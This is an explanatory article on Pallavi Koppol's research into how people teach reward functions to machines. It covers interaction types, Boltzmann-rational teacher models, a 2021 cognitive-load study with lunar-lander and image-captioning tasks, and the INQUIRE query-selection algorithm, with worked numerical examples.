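# Pallavi Koppol's research on how people teach rewards to machines

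## Pallavi Koppol and the problem of learning rewards from people

Pallavi Koppol is a robotics researcher who took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where she worked mainly with Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons. Her field is reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from what people do or say instead of writing it by hand. A reward function is a rule that scores a machine's behaviour, and the machine tries to get the highest score it can. Koppol repeatedly examines what kind of question a machine should ask someone and what burden answering places on that person, while much of the work in the field concerns the machine's side of the exchange.

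The dates in this paragraph come from the news page of HARP Lab, Admoni's research group. In August 2019 Koppol and two fellow students travelled to the University of Massachusetts Lowell for a joint project on robot self-assessment, a robot's ability to judge its own performance. In April 2020 she gave a short talk on human-centred interactive learning at a Carnegie Mellon symposium, and by July a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning had accepted her paper "Iterative Interactive Reward Learning". The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted two more of her papers in April 2021. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) sorted the ways of teaching a machine into four groups and measured how hard people found each. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop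 Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) surveyed how such design choices affect learning.

In May 2022 Koppol proposed a thesis called "Interactive Learning of Individual Human Preferences". *INQUIRE*, a paper by Tesca Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues at that year's Conference on Robot Learning, presented an algorithm that chooses both the kind of question to ask and its content. Fitzgerald, the lead author, had come to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral researcher on the self-assessment project. The lab reported Koppol's successful defence on 1 September 2023. By then the thesis was called "Interactive Machine Learning from Humans: Knowledge Sharing via Mutual Feedback" and also covered feedback from the machine to the person.

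### Why people do not simply write the reward down

Writing a reward by hand is difficult even for a toy problem. Koppol's 2021 study used a simulated lunar lander, which a pilot steers from the keyboard and must land upright between two flag posts. Anyone who watches a few attempts can tell a good landing from a bad one, but it is harder to turn that judgement into numbers. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a study in which people tune a lander's reward by setting weights on its parts, such as side-engine use, main-engine use, crashing and landing safely. A positive weight encourages a behaviour and a negative weight discourages it.

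Suppose a designer gives a lander −1 for every time step with its main engine on, −100 for a crash and +20 for a safe landing. Each number has the right sign, but a careful descent that needs the engine for 150 steps scores −130, while hitting the ground without ever firing the engine scores −100. A machine that maximises this reward will therefore crash. A heavier crash penalty fixes the problem, but only once the designer has noticed it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cite earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the general point that an expert's reward may work well in the environments where the expert developed it and still fail in others.

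People also want different things. *CRED* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, combines the lander's usual goal with preferences that vary from user to user, such as whether the craft should approach from the left or the right and how fast it should descend. No single hand-written rule suits every user, even though they all want a safe landing.

### Four ways to teach a lander

Reward learning replaces the hand-set weights with an exchange between a learner (the machine) and a teacher (the person). The learner presents a query and the teacher responds. The interaction type is the format of the query and response. In the lander's case, they exchange trajectories or judgements about them. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete landing attempt. Fitzgerald and colleagues used four interaction types common in the field.

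In a demonstration, the teacher flies the landing themselves. The learner treats that flight as better than every other flight the teacher could have made from the same starting point, so it gets a lot of information from one response. But the quality of the demonstration depends on how well the teacher flies. Koppol and colleagues note that expertise limits what people can demonstrate, and that nobody can supply very many examples.

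In a preference, the learner shows two landing attempts and the teacher picks the better one. This takes no skill at the controls, but it yields little information per question, since the learner finds out only that one particular attempt is better than another.

In a correction, the teacher changes a single attempt by the learner, say by levelling the craft in the last few seconds. On the simplest reading, the changed version is better than the original, so the correction is a preference between two options, one of which the teacher made. Jeon and colleagues describe a richer reading, from work on robots that people push by hand. The push moves the robot at one moment, and the software smoothly adjusts the rest of the path to fit. The learner assumes that the person chose this push over every other possible push.

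A binary reward is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one attempt. Fitzgerald and colleagues take a thumbs-up to rank the attempt above the alternatives and a thumbs-down to rank it below them. But Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so a mediocre landing by a poor pilot might well earn a thumbs-up. Koppol and colleagues also note from earlier research that people lean towards positive rewards in general.

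### From an answer to a reward

To learn from any of these responses, the learner needs a reward function with parts it can adjust. Fitzgerald and colleagues use a linear one:

$$r(t) = \phi(t) \cdot w$$

Here $t$ is a trajectory, $\phi(t)$ is a list of numbers (features) that describe it, and $w$ is a list with one weight per feature. The reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) used four features for the lander: its average distance from the landing pad, its angle, its velocity and its final distance from the pad. The designer chooses the features in advance, so the learner only has to find four weights to represent what a person wants. A wish that no feature describes, such as saving fuel, cannot enter the reward directly, however many questions the person answers.

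Suppose a smaller version has two features, one measuring how upright the lander is at touchdown and the other how close it is to the midpoint between the flags, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher's weights are 2 for uprightness and 1 for position. Landing A is nearly upright (0.9) but far to one side (0.2), so its reward is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. Landing B is close to the middle (0.8) but badly tilted (0.1), so its reward is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.

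A teacher who never made mistakes would always pick A. Real people misread a video or press the wrong key, and the usual allowance for this is the Boltzmann-rational teacher: a model of a person who picks better options with exponentially higher probability but sometimes errs. For two landings the model gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ (beta) sets how reliable the teacher is. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 2 and 1, the probability of choosing A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher tosses a coin. With $\beta = 20$, the value that Fitzgerald and colleagues chose for all four interaction types, the teacher would pick the worse landing about twice in a billion tries. (The number means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards. If the two rewards were only 0.05 apart, a teacher with $\beta = 20$ would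 again choose the better landing 73% of the time.)

The learner uses this model to infer the teacher's weights from the teacher's choices. Suppose it is considering two candidates, the true pair (2, 1) and the reversed pair (1, 2), and initially gives each a probability of 50%. Under the reversed pair, A scores 1.3 and B scores 1.7, so a teacher with $\beta = 1$ would pick A only 40% of the time. If the teacher does pick A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the true pair from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.40), or about 65%. A learner that assumed $\beta = 20$ would go from 50% to more than 99.9% after the same choice. That is fine if the teacher is that reliable, but if the teacher clicks B by mistake, the same learner becomes almost certain of the wrong weights.

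### One formula for every kind of feedback

By 2020 researchers had methods for learning from many kinds of human behaviour, and the methods often used different mathematics. Jeon and colleagues proposed that most of them fit a single account, in which the robot treats whatever a person does in front of it as an approximately rational choice among options, where better options have higher reward. They call this a reward-rational choice, and it is the clearest formal statement of how the field saw feedback when Koppol was writing her first papers on the subject.

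The account needs two ingredients. One is the set of options $C$ that the person chose from, whether or not anybody listed them. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which turns each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score only behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

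For a preference, $C$ holds the two landings on the screen and $\psi$ leaves them unchanged, which gives the formula used above. For a demonstration, $C$ holds every trajectory the teacher could have flown. For a robot's off switch, $C$ holds two options, pressing it and leaving it alone. $\psi$ maps pressing to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone to whatever the robot was about to do, so a press counts as a preference for the first over the second. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with the others the person could have given.

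Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form. They consider a person who accepts choices that come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the distributions of choices that fit this description, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, with a wider margin giving a lower $\beta$. Maximum entropy means that the model adds no further assumptions, so it is a sensible default when nothing else is known about the person. For the same reason, it doesn't represent the causes of mistakes, such as boredom, a confusing screen or a hard judgement.

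Putting every interaction type in the same form makes them comparable. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a small grid with a rug in it. When the person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the answer rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration rules out more, because the person could also have walked somewhere else.

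The learner can then choose which type of feedback to request by calculating the information gain of each, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the reward function. In Jeon and colleagues' test environments, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner had little information, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. They acknowledged that a wrong model of the person could leave the robot with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

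### The assumption Koppol questioned

Choosing queries in this way assumes that the most informative query in theory is also the best one to put to a person. In the example of the two landings, one bit of information would settle which of the two candidate pairs of weights is right. The expected information from asking "A or B?" is about 0.08 bits with $\beta = 1$ and almost one bit with $\beta = 20$, even though the question and the videos are the same and only the assumed reliability of the teacher differs. So if people answer one type of query carefully and another wearily, a learner that uses one $\beta$ for both may rank the two types wrongly.

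The formal account by Jeon and colleagues allows a separate $\beta$ for each type of feedback, and they remark that it would be straightforward to add demands on people, such as their time, to the calculation. But the values for both have to come from watching people teach.

Before Koppol, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2020) had objected in *Asking Easy Questions* that existing methods picked the questions whose answers the robot was most unsure of, without considering how easily a human could answer them. They proposed an information-gain formula that accounts for the person's uncertainty. If two landings are nearly identical, every candidate reward predicts that the person is about equally likely to choose either one, so the answer would provide almost no information and the learner selects a clearer pair. The formula steers the learner away from hard comparisons, but it doesn't account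 for the effort required by a question's format. Two queries with the same choice probabilities get the same score even if one takes ten seconds to answer and the other takes two minutes of scrubbing through a video.

Other researchers have since considered the teacher's point of view. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that questions that are efficient for a robot may seem arbitrary and misleading to the people watching. The user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests whether explanations make preference queries easier to answer.

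Koppol and colleagues put their objection in terms of cognitive load, the share of a person's working memory that a task takes up. They wrote that learning interactions are often selected for how informative they are to the learner, "without examining how human teachers may differently perceive and respond" to them. Psychologists had long known that people under higher load are more easily distracted and do worse at the task. If some interaction types load people more than others, the type that is most informative in theory could produce the worst data, and a learner that considered only information gain would keep selecting it.

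## Four ways of teaching a machine, and how hard people find them

By 2021 there were too many interaction types to test each one on people. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons grouped them by what the teacher sees and does into four archetypes: Showing, Categorizing, Sorting and Evaluating. The grouping made testing manageable, and they had people try one example of each archetype.

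### The teacher as decision-maker

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions. It consists of the possible states of a situation, the actions available to the decision-maker, a transition rule that gives the next state after each action, and a reward. When a machine learns to land a craft, the machine is the decision-maker, the state includes the craft's position and speed, and the actions are firing its different engines.

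Koppol and colleagues added a second process, in which the teacher makes the decisions. They describe a teaching session, meaning a series of queries of one interaction type together with the teacher's responses, as

$$I = (S_U, A_U, P, R)$$

Here $A_U$ is the set of responses that the interaction type allows, such as a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The state, a member of $S_U$, is whatever the teacher can see of the learner's current parameters, such as the weights in its reward function. The transition rule $P$ is how the learner updates those parameters after a response, and the teacher doesn't need to know how it works. The reward $R$ rises as the learner's output gets closer to what the teacher wants. Suppose the learner gives too much weight to landing in the middle, and shows the teacher a lander lying on its side between the flags. The teacher presses thumbs-down, and the learner lowers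 that weight and makes its next query with a slightly better reward function.

In this setup, the learning algorithm appears only in the transition rule. If an engineer replaces a four-weight linear reward with a neural network, the teacher still watches the same video and chooses between the same two buttons. Researchers can therefore compare binary rewards with demonstrations as tasks for a person, regardless of how the machine uses the answers. The setup also covers people who label a data set in advance, with no learner updating, and in that case it needs only the set of responses.

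Koppol and co-authors also wanted to treat teachers as people who make decisions, sometimes badly, instead of as "oracles in possession of data that is always equally accessible". The process allows for human limits but doesn't model them, since it has no term for fatigue or cognitive load. Their experiment had no learner that updated, so it didn't use the transition rule or the reward. The rest of the paper uses the formalism mostly to count actions.

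### Four features and four archetypes

Let $T$ be the number of time steps in a trajectory and $N$ the number of trajectories in a query. Koppol and colleagues describe each interaction type by four features:

- Query size is the number of learner actions that the teacher has to consider, which is $N \times T$.
- Response size is the number of actions that the teacher gives back.
- Intervention options are the ways of choosing which parts of a trajectory to respond to. The count is 0 if the teacher must answer for the whole query, and $2^T$ if the teacher can include or leave out each time step.
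- Response choice space is the number of different responses the teacher could give.

For a very short flight of five time steps, with four possible actions at each step, the counts are as follows.

| Archetype | Interaction type | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Response choice space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstration | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4⁵ = 1,024 |
| Categorizing | Binary reward | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
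| Sorting | Preference between two | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2! = 2 |
| Evaluating | Critique | 5 | 0 to 5 | 2⁵ = 32 | 2⁵ = 32 |

In Showing, the teacher supplies a whole trajectory without the learner presenting one first. In Categorizing, the teacher gives one judgment of a single trajectory. In Sorting, the teacher orders several trajectories. In Evaluating, the teacher responds to parts of one trajectory, for example by marking the good steps in a critique.

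Binary rewards and preferences both allow two responses, so they differ only in query size and response size. The response size of 2 for a preference is somewhat artificial, because the authors count the answer as an ordering of both landings even though the teacher only has to pick one.

Each archetype has other members. Categorizing includes labelling images, and Sorting includes longer rankings, where four landings can be ranked in 4! = 24 orders. Evaluating includes corrections, and with four possible actions there are 4² = 16 ways to fill in two chosen time steps. The authors even class pressing a robot's off switch as a critique, since it divides the trajectory into an allowed part and a disallowed part.

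In a realistic task, a descent of 150 steps, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible demonstrations and 10⁴⁵ possible critiques, while a binary reward still has two possible values. Koppol and colleagues expected cognitive load to rise, and usability and performance to fall, as response size and response choice space increased. By that reasoning, Showing should be the hardest archetype, because it has the longest response and the most options.

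A later survey of 141 papers, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), identifies nine dimensions of feedback. One is the size of the choice set, which can be binary, discrete or infinite. The four features of 2021 don't cover some of the others, such as whether a person gives feedback deliberately and whether they volunteer it or wait to be asked.

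### The two tasks

Koppol and her co-authors chose the simplest non-trivial example of each archetype, assuming that differences between the archetypes would show up even in these simple cases. They recruited 150 workers through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. After discarding partial and duplicate sessions, they had 144 people, aged 18 to 70, with a mean age of about 27. Half worked on the lunar lander and half captioned images.

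| Archetype | Lunar lander (72 people) | Image captioning (72 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly a landing from the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing | Give one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Select the best portion of one video with a double-ended slider | Select the parts of the image, on a grid, that best justify a caption |

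The authors made the lander trajectories by hand, half of them successes and half failures. The 20 photographs came from a public image collection, one from each of its classes, and an image-recognition network supplied the captions to be judged.

Every participant used all four interaction types and answered five questions with each. Before each type, they read instructions, saw an example of a good response and practised. The researchers balanced the order of the types across participants so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one type. They also kept the buttons, controls and task lengths as similar as they could.

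The slider is a restricted form of critique because it can select only one unbroken stretch of the flight. A five-step flight has 15 such stretches, while a full critique of it allows 32 responses. No participant gave a correction, so the results for Evaluating come entirely from the slider and the grid. The lack of corrections matters because they may demand more of people. Cui and colleagues, in the survey Koppol co-wrote, point out that a teacher who corrects a robot as it moves must decide at every step whether to interrupt and, if so, what the robot should do instead.

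### Measuring the load

The study measured cognitive load in two ways. The first was a secondary task in which participants, while answering, watched a circle that changed colour and pressed a key whenever it turned pink. Someone whose working memory is full should notice the change later, so a longer reaction time indicates a higher load. The second was a single question after each interaction type, in which participants rated on a nine-point scale how much mental effort it had demanded. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*, a paper on the psychology of learning, cites research in which this scale detected small variations.

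For each question, the researchers also recorded the response time and asked participants how confident they were in their answer. After using each type, participants rated their frustration, the type's complexity, its ease of use and their confidence in using it. These items came from two established questionnaires, NASA-TLX for workload and the System Usability Scale. The researchers used only a few items from each to avoid tiring participants, and analysed every item separately. At the end, participants ranked the four types from favourite to least favourite.

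The authors predicted that cognitive load, completion time, confidence and usability would each differ between interaction types, and that people's favourite types would differ between tasks. They concluded that the data supported all five hypotheses, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Evaluating came last

Participants rated Evaluating as more mentally demanding than each of the other three types in both tasks, with p below 0.001 for every comparison. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the types were equally demanding.) In the lander task, they also rated Sorting as more demanding than Categorizing.

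The overall statistics for these ratings seem to contain a misprint. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* uses a Friedman test, which ranks the four types within each person's answers and produces a chi-square value that rises as people's rankings agree more. With four types, this value must exceed about 16.3 for p to fall below 0.001. But the paper reports chi-square values of 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ for the lander and 4.44 × 10⁻¹⁵ for captioning, which would mean almost no difference between the types. These look like p-values printed in the wrong place. As p-values, they would correspond to chi-square values of about 63 and 70, within the range of 27.07 to 102.91 that the paper reports for its confidence and usability ratings. The comparisons between pairs of types come from a separate test, so the finding about Evaluating probably still holds.

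Evaluating also took the longest in both tasks. With the lander, Sorting took longer than Showing and Categorizing, which is unsurprising because Sorting has two videos and Categorizing has one. In both tasks, participants found Evaluating more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use than any other type, and felt least confident using it.

Their confidence in individual answers followed a slightly different pattern. Lander participants were more confident when Showing and Categorizing than when Sorting and Evaluating. Captioning participants were most confident when they typed their own caption, and next most confident when they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

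### The reaction times point the other way

Reaction times to the pink circle gave different results. In captioning, people reacted fastest during Evaluating, the type they rated hardest. If slower reactions indicate a higher load, Evaluating had the lowest load of the four types. With the lander, people reacted significantly more slowly while flying it (Showing) than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (Categorizing). No other pair of types differed significantly.

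Koppol and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and note that earlier research found a similar one between ratings of effort and reaction times. They suggest that unknown factors may affect how much effort people feel. They also point out that people spent longer on the types they found demanding, which may have given them more chances to respond to the circle.

This second explanation is plausible for captioning, where the image stays still and a person can pause to watch the circle. It fits the lander less well, because Evaluating also took longest there but reactions were not significantly faster. When people fly the lander, their hands are already busy at the keyboard, so a late key press may reflect that as much as the load on their memory.

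The paper's abstract describes Evaluating as the most cognitively loading type, and Categorizing and Showing as the least. The conclusion about Evaluating rests mainly on how much effort people said it took. The time they spent gives it some support, but the reaction times in captioning contradict it. The reaction times for the lander also cast doubt on the claim about Showing, because they suggest that flying is more demanding than Categorizing. The evidence that people disliked Evaluating and found it awkward is much more consistent.

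### Why showing was easy

The authors had not expected Showing to be among the easiest types to use. They attribute this to mental shortcuts. A pilot doesn't consider every possible flight before pressing a key, and someone captioning a photograph doesn't consider every word they know. The number of possible responses may therefore be very different from the number a person considers, and the authors concede that their estimates may have been too coarse to capture this.

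The concession makes the taxonomy less useful for predicting difficulty. In the five-step example, the slider offers 15 responses and the keyboard 1,024, but people found the slider harder. Without Showing, the other three types fit the expected order reasonably well, with Categorizing easier than Sorting and Sorting easier than Evaluating. But one large exception among four archetypes makes the rule unreliable for a new interaction type.

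Familiarity could be part of the reason. Many people have played a simple video game or pressed a thumbs-up button, while few have had to mark the part of a picture that justifies a caption. The lander version of Evaluating was also sometimes an odd question, since half of the prepared flights failed and it isn't obvious what the best portion of a failed landing is. The study can't separate these possibilities from the effects of the four features, because each archetype had only one example per task. Koppol and coauthors say they designed it to find differences, not to establish causes.

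The ease of Showing may also depend on the controls, since four keys are much simpler to use than a robot arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared preference queries with hand-guiding a robot, using separate groups of 12 people. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the hand-guiding. Metz and colleagues write that demonstrations generally require more cognitive engagement than other kinds of feedback, which is the opposite of what the lander participants reported. That is a general remark in a survey, so it doesn't disprove the 2021 measurements, but it is a reason for caution about applying them to harder tasks.

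### The favourites differed between tasks

Koppol and colleagues combined the final rankings with a Condorcet method, which compares the options in pairs and counts how many people prefer each one. Evaluating came last in both groups. The lander group put Showing first, followed by Sorting and Categorizing, while the captioning group put Categorizing first, followed by Sorting and Showing.

The authors take this as support for their fifth hypothesis, but they report no significance test for it. The two orders come from different groups of people, and the authors chose not to compare the groups statistically, partly because different people may use the same rating scale in different ways. Some of the pairwise comparisons may also have been close.

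People did not always prefer the types they found easiest. Lander participants preferred Sorting to Categorizing, even though Sorting felt harder, took longer and left them less sure of their answers. In captioning, people were most confident in their answers with Showing, but it came third in their preferences. A designer who wants volunteers to keep teaching a machine might therefore choose a different type from one who wants to minimise their effort.

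### Easy questions and good answers

The study did not test whether cognitive load affects the quality of what people teach. No machine learned a reward function from the answers, and the authors recorded the answers but did not report how many were right. They could have counted some of the mistakes, such as a thumbs-up for a failed landing. The frequency of such mistakes would help to set the Boltzmann-rational teacher's $\beta$ for binary rewards. Confidence is a poor substitute for that count, since a person can be sure of a bad answer.

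That same year, Cui and colleagues said that no existing work had directly studied how these differences in ease and cognitive load affect what a machine learns. They also saw a need for a common measure of the burden of teaching across interaction types, because time captures only part of it and ratings of mental load vary greatly from person to person.

Such a measure would have to weigh the effort each question takes against the number of questions. *Tell me why* (2024) describes a method in which the teacher picks the better of two trajectories and also marks which parts were better or worse, which adds a form of Evaluating to Sorting. The marking takes more mental effort, but it sped up learning, so the learner needed less feedback in total. That result came from an oracle teacher, a program that answers queries using the true reward function and doesn't get tired or careless when the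 questions are hard, as a person might.

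## How a learner can choose what kind of question to ask

Koppol was working on the exchange between teacher and learner before she measured how hard people found it. HARP Lab's notice of her 2020 paper, "Iterative Interactive Reward Learning", gives the title and venue but doesn't describe the method. The venue was a workshop on participatory machine learning. In *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, its organisers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), objected that a system's designers typically have far more power over it than the people it affects, and asked for methods that let those people shape its goals. They limited new research papers to four pages and planned no published proceedings.

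Koppol co-authored two later papers that explain in detail how a learner might choose its questions. The 2021 survey describes the ways a type of question can affect what a machine learns, and INQUIRE, from 2022, turns part of that description into an algorithm.

### Two routes from question to outcome

Cui and colleagues drew a graph of how the interaction type affects the learning outcome. The interaction type affects the training data directly, because it fixes the form of the answer and what the learner may conclude from it. It also affects the data indirectly, because some questions are harder to answer well, and poor answers make the data worse. The training data then determine the learning outcome, which the designer compares with the system's objectives and constraints.

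Their example is a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. It has one model for recognising objects and another for handling them. The first must stay accurate when the lighting changes, and the second must learn to grasp unfamiliar objects from a few examples, without collisions. To teach the robot where new items go, a person could demonstrate a few placements (Showing), rate a placement after watching it (Categorizing), put several candidate locations in order (Sorting) or adjust the robot's grip as it works (Evaluating).

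The indirect effect appears when the robot asks which of two grasps is better and both are equally bad. The teacher may struggle to choose, and the robot cannot learn from either answer how it should hold the object. Noisy labels can also distort measurements of a model's performance, according to research cited in the survey, so a warehouse that tests its robot on badly labelled photographs may not find out how often the robot is wrong.

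For the direct effect, the survey gives a formula. The information gain of interaction type $i$ in state $s$ is

$$\Phi_i(\omega, s) = H(\omega) - \min_{q \in Q_i(\omega,s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_i(q)}\big[H(\omega \mid c)\big]$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the unknown weights and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $Q_i$ is the set of queries that the type allows, and $C_i(q)$ is the set of answers to query $q$. The learner looks for the query that should leave it with the least uncertainty. If 100 trajectories are possible from the current state, it has one way to ask for a demonstration, 100 ways to ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 4,950 ways to ask for a preference between two trajectories.

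### How INQUIRE picks a question

Earlier methods usually chose the best query within one interaction type, or followed a fixed order of types. INQUIRE compares the types with each other before every query. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random sets of weights. Each is a candidate reward function, and their disagreement represents the learner's uncertainty.
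2. Generate $N$ trajectories from the robot's current state by choosing actions at random. They stand in for everything that could happen from there.
3. For each interaction type, list the possible queries and answers, and find the query with the highest expected information gain.
4. Divide each type's best gain by the logarithm of its cost, and put the winning query to the teacher.
5. Add the answer to all the earlier ones, refit the candidate weights, and return to step 2.

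When the session ends, the average of the candidates is the learned reward function.

To compare the types, the algorithm turns every answer into a set of accepted trajectories, $c^+$, and a set of rejected ones, $c^-$.

| Interaction type | Possible queries | Possible answers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | $N$ | The trajectory shown | All the others |
| Preference | Any pair | 2 | The chosen one | The other one |
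| Correction | $N$ | $N$ | The changed version | The original |
| Binary reward, thumbs-up | $N$ | 2 | The attempt | All the others |
| Binary reward, thumbs-down | $N$ | 2 | All the others | The attempt |

The probability of an answer comes from the Boltzmann-rational teacher, with sums added because a thumbs-down accepts many trajectories at once:

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\sum_{t \in c^+} e^{\beta \phi(t) \cdot w}}{\sum_{t \in c^+ \cup c^-} e^{\beta \phi(t) \cdot w}}$$

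The expected information gain of a query is then

$$IG(q) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{c} \sum_{w} P(c \mid w) \log \frac{P(c \mid w)}{\bar{P}(c)}$$

where $\bar{P}(c)$ is the average probability of answer $c$ across the $M$ candidates. If every candidate predicts the same answer, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the question is worthless. A good question is one on which the candidates make confident but conflicting predictions. All four types use the same table of exponentiated rewards, so the program calculates it only once per query.

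At the start of a session, a demonstration can give the learner more information than a question with two possible answers. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidate reward functions, each favouring a different landing. A reliable teacher's demonstration identifies the right one, a gain of three bits, while a preference or a binary reward yields at most one bit.

Later the advantage can reverse. The earlier lander example had two candidate pairs of weights, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and landings A and B. Suppose there is also a perfect landing, D, fully upright and exactly in the middle. D scores 3 under both candidates, so a teacher asked for a demonstration will fly D whichever candidate is right, and the learner finds out nothing. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't help either, because with $\beta = 20$ both candidates predict a thumbs-up for D and a thumbs-down for A and B. But a preference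 between A and B gives the learner almost one bit, because A scores higher under one candidate and B under the other.

### Two details of the calculation

The printed formula for corrections is flawed because it compares each possible correction only with the original trajectory, so the probabilities of the corrections don't add up to 1. For instance, if all $N$ trajectories had the same reward, each would get a probability of one half. The total is therefore not strictly an expected information gain, and it could favour asking for corrections just because many are possible. In the published tests without costs, though, INQUIRE relied on corrections in only one of four tasks.

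The refitting step also affects what the learner asks. The program starts each candidate at a random point and adjusts it to make the teacher's earlier answers more probable. It stops adjusting early to keep the candidates spread out, as Callaghan (2023) explains in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, a master's thesis that reprints the algorithm with its derivations. The algorithm treats the candidates' spread as uncertainty, so its estimate of how much it has left to learn depends partly on when the program stops adjusting them.

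### What a question costs

INQUIRE can also take account of the burden on the teacher. The designer gives each interaction type a cost $\lambda_i$, which may represent time or mental load, and the algorithm chooses the type with the highest value of

$$\frac{IG(q_i^*)}{\log \lambda_i}$$

where $q_i^*$ is the best query of that type. Fitzgerald and colleagues used costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a binary reward.

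Suppose the best demonstration would give the learner 0.60 bits of information and the best preference 0.53. If the learner ignores costs, it asks for the demonstration. If it divides each value by the log of the question's cost, the demonstration scores 0.60 / log 20 = 0.20 and the preference scores 0.53 / log 10 = 0.23, so it asks for the preference.

The algorithm divides by the logarithm of the cost, which makes cost matter much less than dividing by the cost itself. A demonstration costs 20 and a binary reward costs 5, so the demonstration needs log 20 / log 5 = 1.86 times the information to be chosen, rather than four times.

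The ranking also depends on the units of cost. If the costs are in minutes and a designer converts them to seconds, the demonstration's cost becomes 1,200 and the preference's 600. The demonstration then scores higher, 0.085 to 0.083, although the teacher's work hasn't changed. Dividing all four original costs by 5 is worse, because the cost of a binary reward becomes 1, and its score would require dividing by the logarithm of 1, which is 0. A designer who wants to use measured times or effort ratings would do better to divide by the cost itself, because changing the units would then not affect the ranking.

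### The simulated tests

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks with an oracle teacher. Without costs, it chose its questions in the following order.

| Task | What the learner has to find | Types chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimation | Eight hidden numbers | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries, then preferences |
| Linear dynamical system | Eight weights for reaching a goal position with suitable controls | One demonstration, then preferences |
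| Lunar lander | Four weights for a good landing | One demonstration, then preferences, with an occasional further demonstration |
| Pizza topping placement | Four weights for spacing toppings evenly on the left half | One demonstration, then preferences |

The researchers turned demonstrations off in the first task because a demonstration would have revealed the answer. When they added costs, INQUIRE selected more binary reward questions, the lowest-cost type. It selected them at the start of the linear system task, in the middle of the parameter estimation task and at intervals throughout the lander task.

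Each session had 20 queries. In one condition the robot started from a new state each time, and in the other it always started from the same state. Parameter estimation has no states, so it appears only in the second condition. Callaghan describes ten runs, with a check on ten test states after every query. The researchers measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, and how well the robot performed with the learned weights.

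The researchers compared INQUIRE with four learners that each used a single interaction type, and with DemPref, a method Palan, Landolfi and colleagues published in 2019. DemPref asks for three demonstrations and then switches to preference questions, choosing each one to rule out as many candidate weights as it can. They summarised each session by the area under its learning curve, which reflects how early a method improves as well as how well it finishes. By this measure, INQUIRE had the most accurate weights and the best robot performance on average across the tasks. It also had the best average accuracy relative to the effort needed to answer its questions. Its advantage was clearest when every query came from the same state, where a second or third demonstration is likely to repeat the first.

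These results support using more than one interaction type, but they are weaker evidence for choosing the type again before each query. In three of the four tasks, INQUIRE nearly always asked for one demonstration and then for preferences. A designer could make that sequence a fixed rule, but the researchers didn't test that rule. DemPref is close to it, but DemPref asks for three demonstrations and uses a different formula to pick its preference queries, so comparing it with INQUIRE can't separate the effects of those two differences.

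### A teacher who is never careless

Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle teacher is a limitation. To give a demonstration, it generates a batch of random trajectories and returns the best one, so the quality of its demonstrations depends on the batch.

The oracle's binary rewards fit the learner's assumptions less well. Callaghan reports that the oracle gives a thumbs-up to any attempt that reaches the 75th percentile of its sampled trajectories. But the formula for refitting the weights treats a thumbs-up exactly like a demonstration of the same attempt, as if the teacher had picked it out of all $N$ trajectories. An attempt that only just reaches the top quarter therefore gets far too much credit. Binary rewards may do poorly in a test like this partly because of how the learner interprets them.

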